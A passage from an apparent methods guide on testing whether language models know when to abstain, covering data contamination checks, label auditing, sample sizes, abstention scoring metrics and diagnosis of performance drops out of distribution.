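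### Duplicates and shared originals

A prompt isn't out of distribution if the abstention training included a near copy of it. Pairing prompts increases this risk, because the answerable and unanswerable versions and all their paraphrases come from one original. If the answerable version is in the training set and the unanswerable one is in the test set, the model may recognise the problem instead of assessing whether the new version can be answered. The tester should therefore put each family of related prompts entirely in either the training set or the test set. Li and Gu also split their questions by family.

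The next step is to search for accidental duplicates. Liu and colleagues reduced each task to a standard form, so that two tasks differing only in a file name or a timestamp would match. For large collections of text, developers usually look for shared sequences of words. *K2-Horizon* searched all of its training data for eight-unit sequences that also appeared in any of 208 benchmarks, then removed documents that matched the 18 benchmarks it reported results on. In the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents were contaminated.

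Such a low rate can be misleading, because a matching sequence is easy to avoid by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach a model to solve a test item with different wording. On two programming benchmarks, no standard method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found. All the methods together removed 10.9% on one benchmark and 0.6% on the other. They found the duplicates by comparing text embeddings and having a language model judge the closest matches. The model's judgement was necessary because only 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. A set of a few thousand abstention examples is small enough to check this way.

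Removing every duplicate is not enough to make a test out of distribution. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but that comparison is weak because the model was close to chance there. Similarly, a model trained to abstain on half of a dataset may learn what that dataset's unanswerable questions look like. Testers therefore need to hold out the whole dataset, because the other half would still be in distribution.

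### Checking the labels

A question labelled unanswerable may still have an answer, and a model that correctly gives that answer loses credit for it. Majmudar and Filatova expected the targeted deletion to make at least one question unanswerable in 46 of their 53 puzzles. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash the answer key and asked it to check, it classified 13 of those 46 as still solvable. For each of those 13, either the label or Gemini's classification must be wrong.

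Labels on the answerable side can be wrong too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recomputed the answers to MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. At least 27.3% of its 1,047 test labels were probably wrong, and 66 of the questions seemed to have no valid answer. If a tester used MedCalc as a source of answerable controls, a model that abstained on those 66 would appear to over-abstain. Errors on both sides add up in a paired test. If 5% of the labels on each side are wrong, independently, even a perfect model will get a paired accuracy of only about 90%.

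Liu and colleagues checked the answerable task in each pair by running the correct sequence of actions in the simulated environment before accepting the pair. Human reviewers then judged whether that task was possible, whether the other task gave a real reason to decline, and whether the system prompt was free of hints at either response. A majority of reviewers rated 136 of 140 sampled pairs as well designed. Study authors reviewed the first 100 pairs, but three outsiders gave similar ratings to the other 40.

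Labels that depend on what a model knows, including those for outdated knowledge, also have to be checked again for each new model.

### Checking whether the wording gives the label away

The tester can train a simple classifier to predict from a prompt's text whether the right response is to abstain. The classifier should be trained on some families of prompts and tested on others. If its AUROC is near 0.5, word choice alone reveals little about whether to abstain. Datasets can differ a lot in this respect, as shown by the word-only classifier that did far better on SelfAware than on CREPE. Models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings have also learned to rely on word cues.

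Twins don't remove this problem automatically. If every unanswerable prompt replaced a weight with an age, as in the example about the dog, "years old" would become a reliable sign that the model should decline. To avoid this, the tester can replace the weight with a breed or a colour in some pairs, and mention the dog's age in some of the answerable prompts. In AgentAbstain, the tasks to carry out average 308 characters and the tasks to decline average 310. That makes length nearly useless as a cue but doesn't rule out telltale words.

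Another check is to construct the unanswerable questions differently. Wagner used SelfAware to train a probe on one small model's activations, then tested the probe on plain factual questions about real and invented countries. These share no vocabulary or genre with SelfAware's philosophical unanswerable questions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the country questions, and a probe trained on those questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. Both results are well below the near-perfect scores from training and testing on SelfAware, but they are better evidence that the probe detects something besides familiar words.

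### What remains unknown about pretraining

All of these checks can be run on the abstention training set, but pretraining data is much harder to check, even when the developer has published it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and all of its later training data. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in one programming benchmark and 76% of the problems in another, although Olmo's developers had already tried to remove benchmark material. Outside testers can't search a closed model's training data.

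Writing new questions reduces the risk. Liu and colleagues can generate new tasks automatically and are keeping some unpublished. However, their generator starts from instructions in eight existing benchmarks, so a model may have seen the original instructions.

Leaked questions can distort an abstention score in either direction. A model that remembers the answerable original may fill in what is missing from the unanswerable version, while one that has read a discussion of the unanswerable version may remember that it has no answer. The first may have happened with the linguistics puzzles, which were published between 2010 and 2025. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well on an altered copy that it had judged unsolvable as on the original. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after an important example was deleted.

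Memory is only one possible explanation. A solver can sometimes work out a missing word from parts of other words. Each score also averages all the questions in a puzzle, most of which the deletion didn't affect, and each model attempted each version only once. Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to separate these explanations. In a case like this, a tester can report which data they searched and how, and say that the model may have seen the questions in pretraining.

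### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a model abstains on 65% of familiar unanswerable prompts and 55% of unfamiliar ones. Whether this drop means anything depends on the number of prompts. For two independent sets with abstention rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the 95% margin on the difference is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With both rates near 60%, this gives a margin of about 14 points for 100 prompts in each set and about 4 points for 1,000. The ten-point drop could easily be chance in the smaller test but not in the larger one. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

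The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but paraphrases of the same question are not. If each original has *m* versions, and results for versions of the same original have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* prompts give only about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 100 originals, ten versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 182 independent ones, and the margin is about 10 points instead of 4.

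A tester who gives two models the same prompts, or compares each prompt with a reworded version, can get a smaller margin of error by counting only the cases where the results differ. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both had usable results on 251 pairs. Gemini alone passed 35 of them and Opus alone passed 36, so the two did about equally well. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −7.2 to +5.5 points. Testing each model on a separate set of 251 pairs would have given a margin of nearly 9 points either way.

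Results for a single reason to abstain need more caution. AgentAbstain has between 30 and 39 pairs per scenario, so a score of 40% on one scenario has a margin of error of about 17 points. Results also vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran two models three times each, the outcome changed at least once on 16.2% of the tasks GPT-5.5 should have declined, and on 37.3% for Kimi K2.5. Most of the changes cancelled out, so overall paired accuracy varied by only 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 3.3 for Kimi K2.5. One run can therefore give a reasonable overall score, but testing whether a model fails on a particular pair takes several runs.

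## Scoring a model that may decline to answer

A person or a grading program marks each of the model's replies as correct, wrong or an abstention. Any definite answer to an unanswerable prompt counts as wrong. Graders make mistakes, but the choice of score matters even when every reply is marked correctly, because several common scores are high for a model that declines everything and others favour a model that always guesses.

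### Coverage, selective risk and utility

If a model answers *A* of *N* prompts and gets *W* of those answers wrong, then

coverage *c* = *A*/*N*

selective risk *r* = *W*/*A*

Coverage is the share of prompts the model answers, and selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. Neither is enough alone. A model can usually lower its risk by answering fewer prompts, and one that answers only a single easy prompt may have a risk of zero.

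Utility combines the two. Under the threshold rule, a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, an error costs *t* and an abstention scores zero, so the average score over all prompts is

utility = ((*A* − *W*)(1 − *t*) − *Wt*)/*N* = *c*(1 − *r* − *t*)

Since 1 − *r* is the accuracy of the answers given, utility is positive exactly when that accuracy exceeds the threshold. Suppose a tester sets the threshold at 0.65 and gives a model 1,000 familiar prompts and 1,000 stress prompts:

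| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 600 | 550 |
| Errors | 60 | 220 |
| Coverage | 60% | 55% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 40% |
| Utility | 0.60 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.65) = +0.150 | 0.55 × (1 − 0.40 − 0.65) = −0.0275 |

The risk quadrupled, and the model now does worse than if it had declined every prompt. With 1,000 independent prompts, the 95% margin on the second utility is about 0.023, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who tracked only how often the model declined would see little change, because coverage fell by only five points. If the model had answered only 300 of the stress prompts, with 60 errors, it would have scored +0.045.

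The result depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the same out-of-distribution replies have a utility of +0.055. Wen and colleagues list a score called effective reliability, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of errors, divided by the number of prompts. This is always twice the utility at a threshold of 0.5, so here it is +0.11, which would make the model seem worth using. The tester should therefore base the threshold on how much harm errors would do in the intended use, and choose it before seeing the results.

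A model's utility can be positive even when some of its answers lower it. For example, if 40 of the 60 in-distribution errors came from the 100 least certain answers, those answers were only 60% accurate, and withholding them would raise utility from 0.150 to 0.155.

On the other two scales described earlier, the in-distribution score of 0.150 becomes 0.43 if an abstention earns zero and 0.80 if it earns *t*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives results on both because the possible gain over declining everything shrinks as the threshold rises. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) measures the shortfall from a perfect score instead. If each abstention adds 1 to the shortfall, each error adds 1/(1 − *t*), so at a threshold of 0.65 one error adds as much as about 2.9 abstentions.

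Negative utilities also occur in practice. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the error penalty stated in the prompt and asked models for their confidence. Their stated confidence hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be correct. But the models kept answering even when abstaining had higher expected utility, and their utility fell well below zero on two very hard question sets, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA.

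### Abstention precision, recall and F1

Benchmarks that label each prompt as answerable or unanswerable often use another group of scores, which measure how well a model's abstentions pick out the unanswerable prompts:

- Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable prompts that the model declines.
- Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable prompts.
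- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that declines everything has a recall of 1. If a share *p* of the prompts is unanswerable, its precision is *p*, so

F1 = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

This is 0.18 when a tenth of the prompts are unanswerable, 0.67 when half are and 0.95 when nine tenths are.

AbstentionBench includes answerable questions, but a model that declines every prompt can still get a fairly high F1. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* used a sample in which 44.7% of the prompts were unanswerable, so declining all of them would give an F1 of 0.618. Its trained model scored 0.472 when the prompt gave abstention the lowest value tested (0.2) and 0.677 with the most cautious instruction, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 0.590. These three scores seem to be averages over datasets, whereas 0.618 is for all the prompts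 together, so the comparison is rough. Part of the rise from 0.472 to 0.677 could come simply from declining more often.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found the same weakness in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five models scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

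F1 also changes with the share of prompts that are unanswerable, which may differ between the familiar set and the stress set. Suppose a model declines 80% of unanswerable prompts and 10% of answerable ones. Its F1 is 0.84 if half of the prompts are unanswerable, but 0.59 if only a tenth are. A tester could mistake this drop for a failure to generalise, although the model declines each type of prompt at the same rate in both cases.

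Reporting the two rates separately avoids the problem. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports the abstention rate on its 300 unanswerable questions and the rate of attempted answers on its 700 answerable ones. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 0.85 for the model in the example, whatever the proportion of unanswerable questions, and 0.5 for any model that always declines or always answers. Both rates still depend on which replies count as abstentions. Without access to search results, the models in *DeclineCraft* declined 17.1% of the unanswerable questions on average, or 49.5% if replies that denied the question's premise are also counted.

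Papers also define recall differently. Kirichenko and colleagues use the definition above, while Wen and colleagues use a larger denominator that also includes wrong answers to answerable questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, does the same as Wen and colleagues. Recall figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Kirichenko and colleagues make recall their main measure because the models they tested generally had high precision. That is reasonable for those models, but abstention training could raise recall to 1 by teaching a model to decline everything.

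Neither definition works well for questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. Under the narrow definition, a wrong answer has no effect on F1, while an abstention lowers it. Under the wider one, both lower F1 by the same amount, so guessing is better if the guess has any chance of being right. F1 therefore encourages guessing under both definitions, much as ordinary accuracy does. It is better to use F1 for unanswerable prompts and utility for questions the model should decline because it doesn't know the answer.

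### Scores for confidence estimates

In selective answering, each answer has a confidence score, and the tester can vary the threshold. Accepting the answers one at a time, from the most confident to the least, gives a coverage and a risk at every step. Together these points form the risk–coverage curve. Here is an example with five answers:

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage so far | Risk so far |
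|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.60 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.50 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

The area under the curve (AURC) is approximately the average of the risks in the last column, 0.197 in this case. Lower is better.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

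Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AURC and AUROC use only the order of the answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) also takes the size of the confidence scores into account. The tester puts the answers into groups with similar confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

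ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *n* answers. If the top three answers form one group and the bottom two another, the average confidences are 0.883 and 0.55, and the accuracies are 0.667 and 0.5. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.217 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.15. Different groups could give a different value.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

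Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

For the five answers it is 0.2125, and lower is again better.

These scores can disagree. Halving all five confidences would leave the AUROC and AURC unchanged but make the ECE and the Brier score worse. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 would reduce the ECE to zero, since 60% of the answers are right. But the AUROC would be 0.5, and the confidences would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. The Brier score would rise to 0.24, because it depends both on calibration and on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

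The Brier score is also closely related to utility. Suppose the model answers whenever *q* exceeds the threshold, and the tester averages the resulting utility over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For one question this gives

∫₀^*q* (*y* − *t*) d*t* = *qy* − *q*²/2 = ½(*y* − (*q* − *y*)²)

Averaged over a whole test, this is half the difference between accuracy at full coverage and the Brier score. For the five answers it is (0.6 − 0.2125)/2, or about 0.19. The Brier score is therefore a sensible choice when testers don't know how harmful errors will be, while utility at a single threshold is better when they do.

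AURC is harder to interpret in stress tests because accuracy often falls on out-of-distribution prompts. This alone can make AURC worse, even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that when two models have the same accuracy, one has a better risk–coverage curve throughout if and only if it also has a better ROC curve, which AUROC summarises. Some researchers try to correct for differences in accuracy by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking, but according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), the corrected score still depends on accuracy.

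AURC and AUROC also can't show whether a threshold chosen in advance still works, because neither uses a fixed threshold. A developer usually sets the threshold on familiar questions. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023), which covers questions about images, notes that a threshold chosen for a certain level of risk doesn't carry over to out-of-distribution questions. Its evaluation therefore applies a threshold chosen on validation data to the test data and reports a score that penalises errors. A tester using stress prompts can likewise report utility at the original threshold alongside AUROC. If utility falls but AUROC doesn't, confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, and a new threshold may be enough.

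### Why to compare methods at equal coverage

Abstention training usually produces a model with one coverage and one risk, whereas selective answering gives a curve of risk against coverage. This makes models hard to compare, as *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but the second answers 72% correctly, against 4.95% for the first. Neither comparison shows which model is better at deciding what to decline, since the second might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%.

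Utility can show which model is more useful at a given threshold. By the formula above, the second model is more useful at any threshold below about 0.89. But its advantage comes mostly from answering more questions, so utility also doesn't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain.

*I-CALM* (2026) asks the model for its best guess after every abstention. The score is the share of would-be errors that the model declined minus the share of would-be correct answers that it declined. A model that declines at random scores about zero, however often it declines. The method assumes that a forced guess is a fair substitute for the answer the model would otherwise have given.

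Another approach is to compare risks at the same coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage. A model trained to abstain may never reach those levels, so Zhang and colleagues match its coverage instead. If the trained model answers *k* questions, they take the *k* most confident answers from selective answering and compare the error rates.

#### Answering ability and distinguishing ability

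At equal coverage, a method can have a lower risk because it answers more questions correctly or because it declines more of the questions it would have got wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing each method's replies with those of the original model, which answers everything. Any method's error count is the original number of errors, minus the net number of answers it corrected, minus the number of original errors it turned into abstentions. Dividing by the number of questions answered gives

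*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐₙₛ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_dis

where *r*₀ is the original model's error rate. *G*ₐₙₛ, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the original model had got wrong. When two methods start from the same model and have the same coverage, only these two terms can differ.

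One comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and penalises errors. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the trained model answered 72.7% with a risk of 16.21%. Selective answering with the original model had a risk of 22.11% at the same coverage. TruthRL's answering ability was 6.13%, against zero for selective answering, which doesn't change any answers. The trained model's distinguishing ability was slightly lower, at 86.23% against 86.83%, so its risk was 5.9 points lower entirely because it gave better answers.

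The full comparison covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, making nine combinations. The result depended on how selective answering measured confidence:

| Method | Average distinguishing ability | Average answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |
| Selective answering, probability of the answer's words | 59.47% | about 0 |
| Selective answering, model's rating of its own answer | 74.84% | about 0 |
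| Selective answering, semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0 |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the model as more confident when most of them fell into one group. TruthRL was no better than this estimator at choosing which questions to decline, though it would have seemed much better if they had compared it with only the weakest estimator.

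The split classifies abstentions by the original model's errors, so if a model learns the answer to a question during training but still declines to answer, the abstention counts as good. Distinguishing ability can therefore miss some over-abstention by the trained model.

#### Training for accuracy first

If the advantage of abstention training lies in better answers, ordinary accuracy training should provide much of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for correct answers, then applying selective answering to the trained models. They compared this method with three kinds of abstention training. TruthRL and UCPO use reinforcement learning, while R-Tuning trains on written examples. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training questions.

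With a probe as the confidence estimator, their method had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO, each at the other method's coverage. Their method won only 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL, and its mean advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where its risk was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.30 points higher on average.

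Accuracy training sometimes made confidence estimates worse, especially on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AURC still improved in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and estimator, often because better answers outweighed a lower AUROC. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues refitted it afterwards.

Selective answering also lets the developer change coverage after training. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, but in eight of the nine combinations its coverage varied by less than five percentage points. A threshold can only reduce a TruthRL model's coverage further, because the model gave no answers to the questions it declined.

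None of the test sets was out of distribution. According to the appendix, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, using only that dataset's training questions, and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. They randomly split PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, into training and test questions. They also fitted each probe on training questions from the dataset it was tested on.

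The ranking of the methods could therefore change on stress prompts. A probe may have learned which subjects the model is bad at, as Seo and colleagues found, and lose accuracy when the subjects change. Semantic entropy doesn't depend on such training, but it could fail in other ways, for instance if the model repeats the same wrong answer every time. Matching coverage by ranking the test answers also gives selective answering an advantage that a deployed system wouldn't have, because a threshold set on familiar questions may produce a different coverage on new ones. A test of generalisation should keep the probe and the threshold fixed, and report both the resulting utility and the risk at matched coverage.

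## Finding the cause of a performance drop

In the earlier scoring example, a model's utility fell from +0.150 on familiar questions to −0.0275 on stress prompts. The model may be worse at judging when to abstain on the new questions, but the questions may also be harder, or the grader may be rejecting more right answers. The table lists five possible causes in a sensible order for checking them.

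| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader makes more mistakes | Have people mark a random sample from both sets | The drop shrinks under the human marks |
| The share of unanswerable prompts has changed | Score answerable and unanswerable prompts separately | Both scores stay the same and only their average moves |
| The new questions are harder | Make the model answer everything | Accuracy falls but AUROC doesn't |
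| Confidence ranks the answers less well | Compare AUROC on the two sets | AUROC falls |
| The threshold no longer fits | Refit it on a small sample of new prompts and test it on the rest | Utility recovers |

Several causes can act at once, and one can bring about another. Grading comes first because every other check relies on correct marks.

### Grading errors

Many studies use exact match, which accepts an answer only if it has the same wording as a reference answer. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) manually checked answers to NQ-Open, a set of real users' questions. In more than half of the cases where word matching had failed, the answer meant the same as the reference.

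Graders make such mistakes more often on some datasets than on others, which can change the size of a drop. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), GPT-4 scored 82.1% on TriviaQA and 61.8% on Natural Questions by word matching, a drop of 20.3 points. Human graders gave it 86.8% and 80.3%, a drop of 6.5 points, so about two thirds of the apparent drop came from errors in word matching.

Grading errors can also change which confidence score looks best. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, used exact-match marks to choose among several ways of rescaling a model's stated confidence. On 141 test answers, the chosen versions had a Brier score 0.239 better than the raw confidence according to exact match, but 0.103 worse according to people. Let *p* and *q* be the confidences that two methods give an answer, *s* the grader's mark and *y* the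 true one. The grader then shifts the difference between the two Brier scores by

−2 × average of (*p* − *q*)(*s* − *y*)

so a grading error matters only where the methods disagree. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Each of these errors favoured the method with less confidence in a right answer. At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen versions withheld 57.4 more right answers per 100 than the raw confidence did, and stopped only 7.8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions the reversal was much smaller (0.017) and could have been chance.

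Grading errors can also distort AUROC. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, ranked seven confidence scores by AUROC, first with human marks and then with automated ones. Poor automated graders hurt the best scores most, often dropping the top one to between fourth and sixth place. Of the 61 papers they surveyed that used automated grading, only 14 had compared the grader with people.

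Labels for unanswerable prompts can go wrong in the same way. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) studied models that answer from documents found by a search system. A common shortcut labels a question as unanswerable if the search found none of the documents listed as relevant, although other documents it found may contain the answer. From the weakest search system to the strongest, the share of these labels that were correct fell from 68% to 10%, according to a language model that read the documents. An audit by a different model put the fall at 70% to 21%. The share fell partly because truly unanswerable cases became rarer, but the labels also became worse at distinguishing unanswerable cases from answerable ones. With the strongest search system, Qwen3-4B seemed to recognise unanswerable cases hardly better than chance when scored against the shortcut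 labels, but had an AUROC of 0.72 when scored against labels based on the documents' content. A developer who upgraded the search system could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped recognising when to abstain.

People can check for grading errors by marking a random sample of replies from each set without seeing the automatic marks. The sample should include replies that the grader accepted, because a lenient grader can hide a drop in performance.

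### A different share of unanswerable prompts

Let *u* be the share of unanswerable prompts. Total utility is then an average of the utilities on the two kinds of prompt:

utility = (1 − *u*) × *U*(answerable) + *u* × *U*(unanswerable)

Suppose a model scores +0.20 on answerable prompts and −0.13 on unanswerable ones. Its total is +0.167 if a tenth of the prompts are unanswerable and +0.035 if half are, even though its behaviour on each kind is the same. The tester can remove this effect by calculating both totals with the same share of unanswerable prompts, *u*.

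*DeclineCraft* does something similar with F1. Its balanced F1 is 2*A*/(1 + *A* + *B*), where *A* is the share of answerable questions that a model tries to answer and *B* is the share of unanswerable questions that it tries to answer. This formula treats the two groups as equal in size. A model that tries to answer every question still scores 0.67.

A change in the mix can also distort comparisons between models. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) covers predictions from tables such as medical records. One method seemed to improve F1 by 0.089 on a new population with more cases of diabetes, although AUROC did not change. The F1 advantage disappeared when the researchers chose the baseline's threshold on the original data too.

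AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of unanswerable prompts when it compares answerable prompts with unanswerable ones, but it does when it compares right answers with wrong ones and any answer to an unanswerable prompt counts as wrong. Suppose a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong answer to an answerable prompt 80% of the time, but a higher confidence than an answer to an unanswerable prompt only 60% of the time. If a quarter of the wrong answers are to unanswerable prompts, AUROC is 0.75. If three quarters are, the same model's AUROC is 0.65.

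### Harder questions

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares selective answering with a perfect ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a model would get a share *a* of all questions right, a perfect ranking at coverage *c* has an accuracy of 100% when *c* is at most *a*, and *a*/*c* otherwise. At 80% coverage, the best possible accuracy is therefore 100% for a model that gets 80% of all questions right, but 75% for one that gets 60% right. If the model's actual accuracy at that coverage falls from 92% to 70%, harder questions are enough to explain the drop, because the gap to the best possible accuracy shrinks from 8 points to 5. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) found this with image classifiers, whose selective answering seemed to get worse on new images until the researchers accounted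 for the fall in basic accuracy.

Harder questions can increase selective risk even if a model's confidence filter is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the filter lets through 60% of the model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If the model gets 50 of 100 familiar questions right, the filter shows 30 right answers and 5 wrong ones, a selective risk of 14%. If the model gets only 20 of 100 new questions right, the filter shows 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a risk of 40%. The risk rises because the model produces fewer right answers and more wrong ones. The best possible accuracy doesn't reflect this increase, since a perfect ranking would make no errors at either coverage (35% and 20%).

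### Ranking or threshold?

AUROC uses only the order of the answers, so moving the threshold or rescaling the confidences can't repair a fall in AUROC. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, give an example. They trained two probes to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. For one probe, the unanswerable training examples kept their passages, and for the other they left the passage blank. They then calibrated both probes on the same complete examples. On new articles, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B had AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.923, and Brier scores of 0.088 and 0.106. A Brier score has three parts:

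Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + *a*(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the share of positive cases, here the answerable questions. Discrimination measures how well the probabilities separate the two groups. It accounted for 0.015 of the gap between the two Brier scores, and miscalibration for only about 0.002. Further calibration would therefore have gained very little.

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found a case where the threshold caused most of the performance drop. They identified a direction in a model's activations that separated answerable from unanswerable questions about SQuAD passages, then applied it to SelfAware. Keeping the direction but replacing the SQuAD threshold with a new one raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.74. On CREPE, whose questions have false premises, a new threshold raised F1 from 0.46 to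 0.62, so the threshold was again part of the problem, but the direction separated those questions less well. Wrong labels also accounted for 26 of the 100 errors that Lavi and colleagues reviewed on in-distribution data.

The next section describes a similar case, in which the confidence scores from a reward-training method called RLCR kept their ranking on new data but became less well calibrated.

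#### How many prompts a refit takes

The number of labelled questions needed depends on how certain the tester wants to be. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) looks for thresholds that keep risk below 10% with 95% confidence. Twenty-five labelled questions are too few for this, because a model with a true risk of 10% would get all 25 right 7% of the time (0.9²⁵). When the threshold was refitted on labelled questions from the new dataset, Llama-3.1-8B could answer 28% of questions with 50 examples, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. The old threshold, from a harder dataset, had let it answer only 29%, so a threshold that doesn't fit can be too cautious as well as too lax.

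The same paper changed the prompt so that Qwen3-4B reasoned step by step. The old threshold then gave a risk of 20.3%. A new threshold reduced the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Whether the new threshold was better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. It raised utility from −0.002 to +0.048 when answering was worthwhile only above 80% accuracy, but lowered it from 0.200 to 0.156 when answering was worthwhile above 50%.

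Existing thresholds sometimes still work on new data. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds chosen on one set of long factual answers gave roughly the intended risk on another set.

#### How harder questions spoil a threshold

Confidence can keep its ranking and still become too high because right answers have become rarer. Suppose the confidence scores of right answers keep the same distribution on the new questions, and so do those of wrong answers. If the model's overall accuracy changes from *a* to *a*′, then for any given confidence score

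new odds of being right = old odds × [*a*′/(1 − *a*′)] / [*a*/(1 − *a*)]

If accuracy falls from 50% to 20%, the last factor is 0.25. For an answer with a stated confidence of 80%, the odds of being right fall from 4 to 1 to even, so it is right only half the time. AUROC hasn't changed, and a refit would correct the confidence, but the underlying cause is that the questions are harder.

### A worked example: from TriviaQA to NQ-Open

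In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven and colleagues tried two ways of making Qwen3-14B decline factual questions it would get wrong. In one, they trained the model itself with rewards. In the other, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights, to judge whether a proposed answer was right.

The selector learned from 8,000 proposed answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Terven and colleagues then used 500 more TriviaQA questions to convert its raw score into a probability, and the system showed an answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. They tested it on 2,000 further TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, without refitting the conversion for NQ-Open. The test thresholds were 0.65 and 0.85, while the reward training used 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. These new thresholds tested only the reward-trained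 models, since the selector's training didn't involve thresholds at all. They repeated all training with three random seeds. The selector's results, graded by exact match, were:

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | +0.0425 | −0.0120 |
| Coverage | 30.9% | 9.5% |
| Selective risk | 14.5% | 43.0% |
| AUROC | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| Brier score | 0.154 | 0.172 |

On NQ-Open, the system did worse than it would have by declining every question. A change in the share of unanswerable prompts can't be the cause, because every question in both sets has a reference answer.

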